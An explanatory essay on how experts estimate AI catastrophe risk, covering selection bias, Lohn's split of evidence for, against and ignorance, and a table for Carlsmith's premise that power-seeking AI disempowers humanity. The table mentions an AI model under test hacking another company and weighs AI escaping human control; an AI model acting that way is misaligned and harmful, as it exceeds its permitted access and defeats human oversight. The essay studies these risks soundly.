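Experts can come to agree on an untestable premise without learning anything about it. If half of all students accept such a premise on a hunch, and those who do are nine times as likely to enter the field, 90% of the field will accept it. If they are wrong, no later results will expose the mistake, as they would for a testable premise.

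Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something like this has happened with AI risk. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, which also gives them reason to fear it. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting has a similar bias, because many forecasters belong to communities concerned with existential risk. Published medians may add to the effect, since later forecasters can start from them and adjust only slightly.

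Selection could also produce agreement among sceptics. Researchers who think powerful AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it or leave companies that do, so the people who remain will be less worried on average. The number of people who agree is therefore weak evidence on either side. It would be more informative to ask experts what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds, and to compare them with people who took up the subject for unrelated reasons.

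### How to mark an untestable premise

A reader who sees "25%" can't tell whether the expert has strong evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Based on the seen sides alone, the chance of a star is 1/3. In general, if C is the certainty that an event will happen and N the certainty that it won't, the probability is C / (C + N).

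Lohn applies this to the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was 25%. They could have meant 25% certainty of a catastrophe, 75% certainty that there won't be one, and no ignorance. They could also have meant 0.1% certainty of a catastrophe, 0.3% certainty that there won't be one, and 99.6% ignorance, which gives the same 25%. He recommends still asking experts for a probability, then asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

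The answers also affect how much a second expert's view should add to the first. In Lohn's example, two experts are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns 70% to ignorance. If they reached their views independently, their combined certainty is about 7.8%. If they simply read the same articles, it is 5.2%, about midway between their separate figures.

Lohn admits that these numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining them can give odd results. A report can avoid most of that difficulty by describing the evidence in words and leaving the ignorance visible. An entry for Carlsmith's fifth premise might look like this:

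| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | If power-seeking AI causes $1 trillion of damage by 2070, it goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity by then. |
| Why evidence can't settle it in time | It has never happened, it concerns future systems, and it depends on how governments respond. |
| Evidence for | An AI model under test hacked another company in July 2026. |
| Evidence against | At the end of 2025, AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. |
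| Largely unknown | Whether far more capable systems would seek control, and whether governments could stop them after a disaster. |
| What to watch | How quickly companies and governments contain smaller incidents. |
| Estimates | Carlsmith 40% (2021); superforecasters' median 5% (2023). |
| Effect on the total | With Carlsmith's other figures, 5.1% or 0.6%. |

The probability of the value premise should not be multiplied with the others. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his first five premises gives a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070. A report can publish that figure, describe the futures it covers, and let readers decide how many of those futures to call catastrophes.
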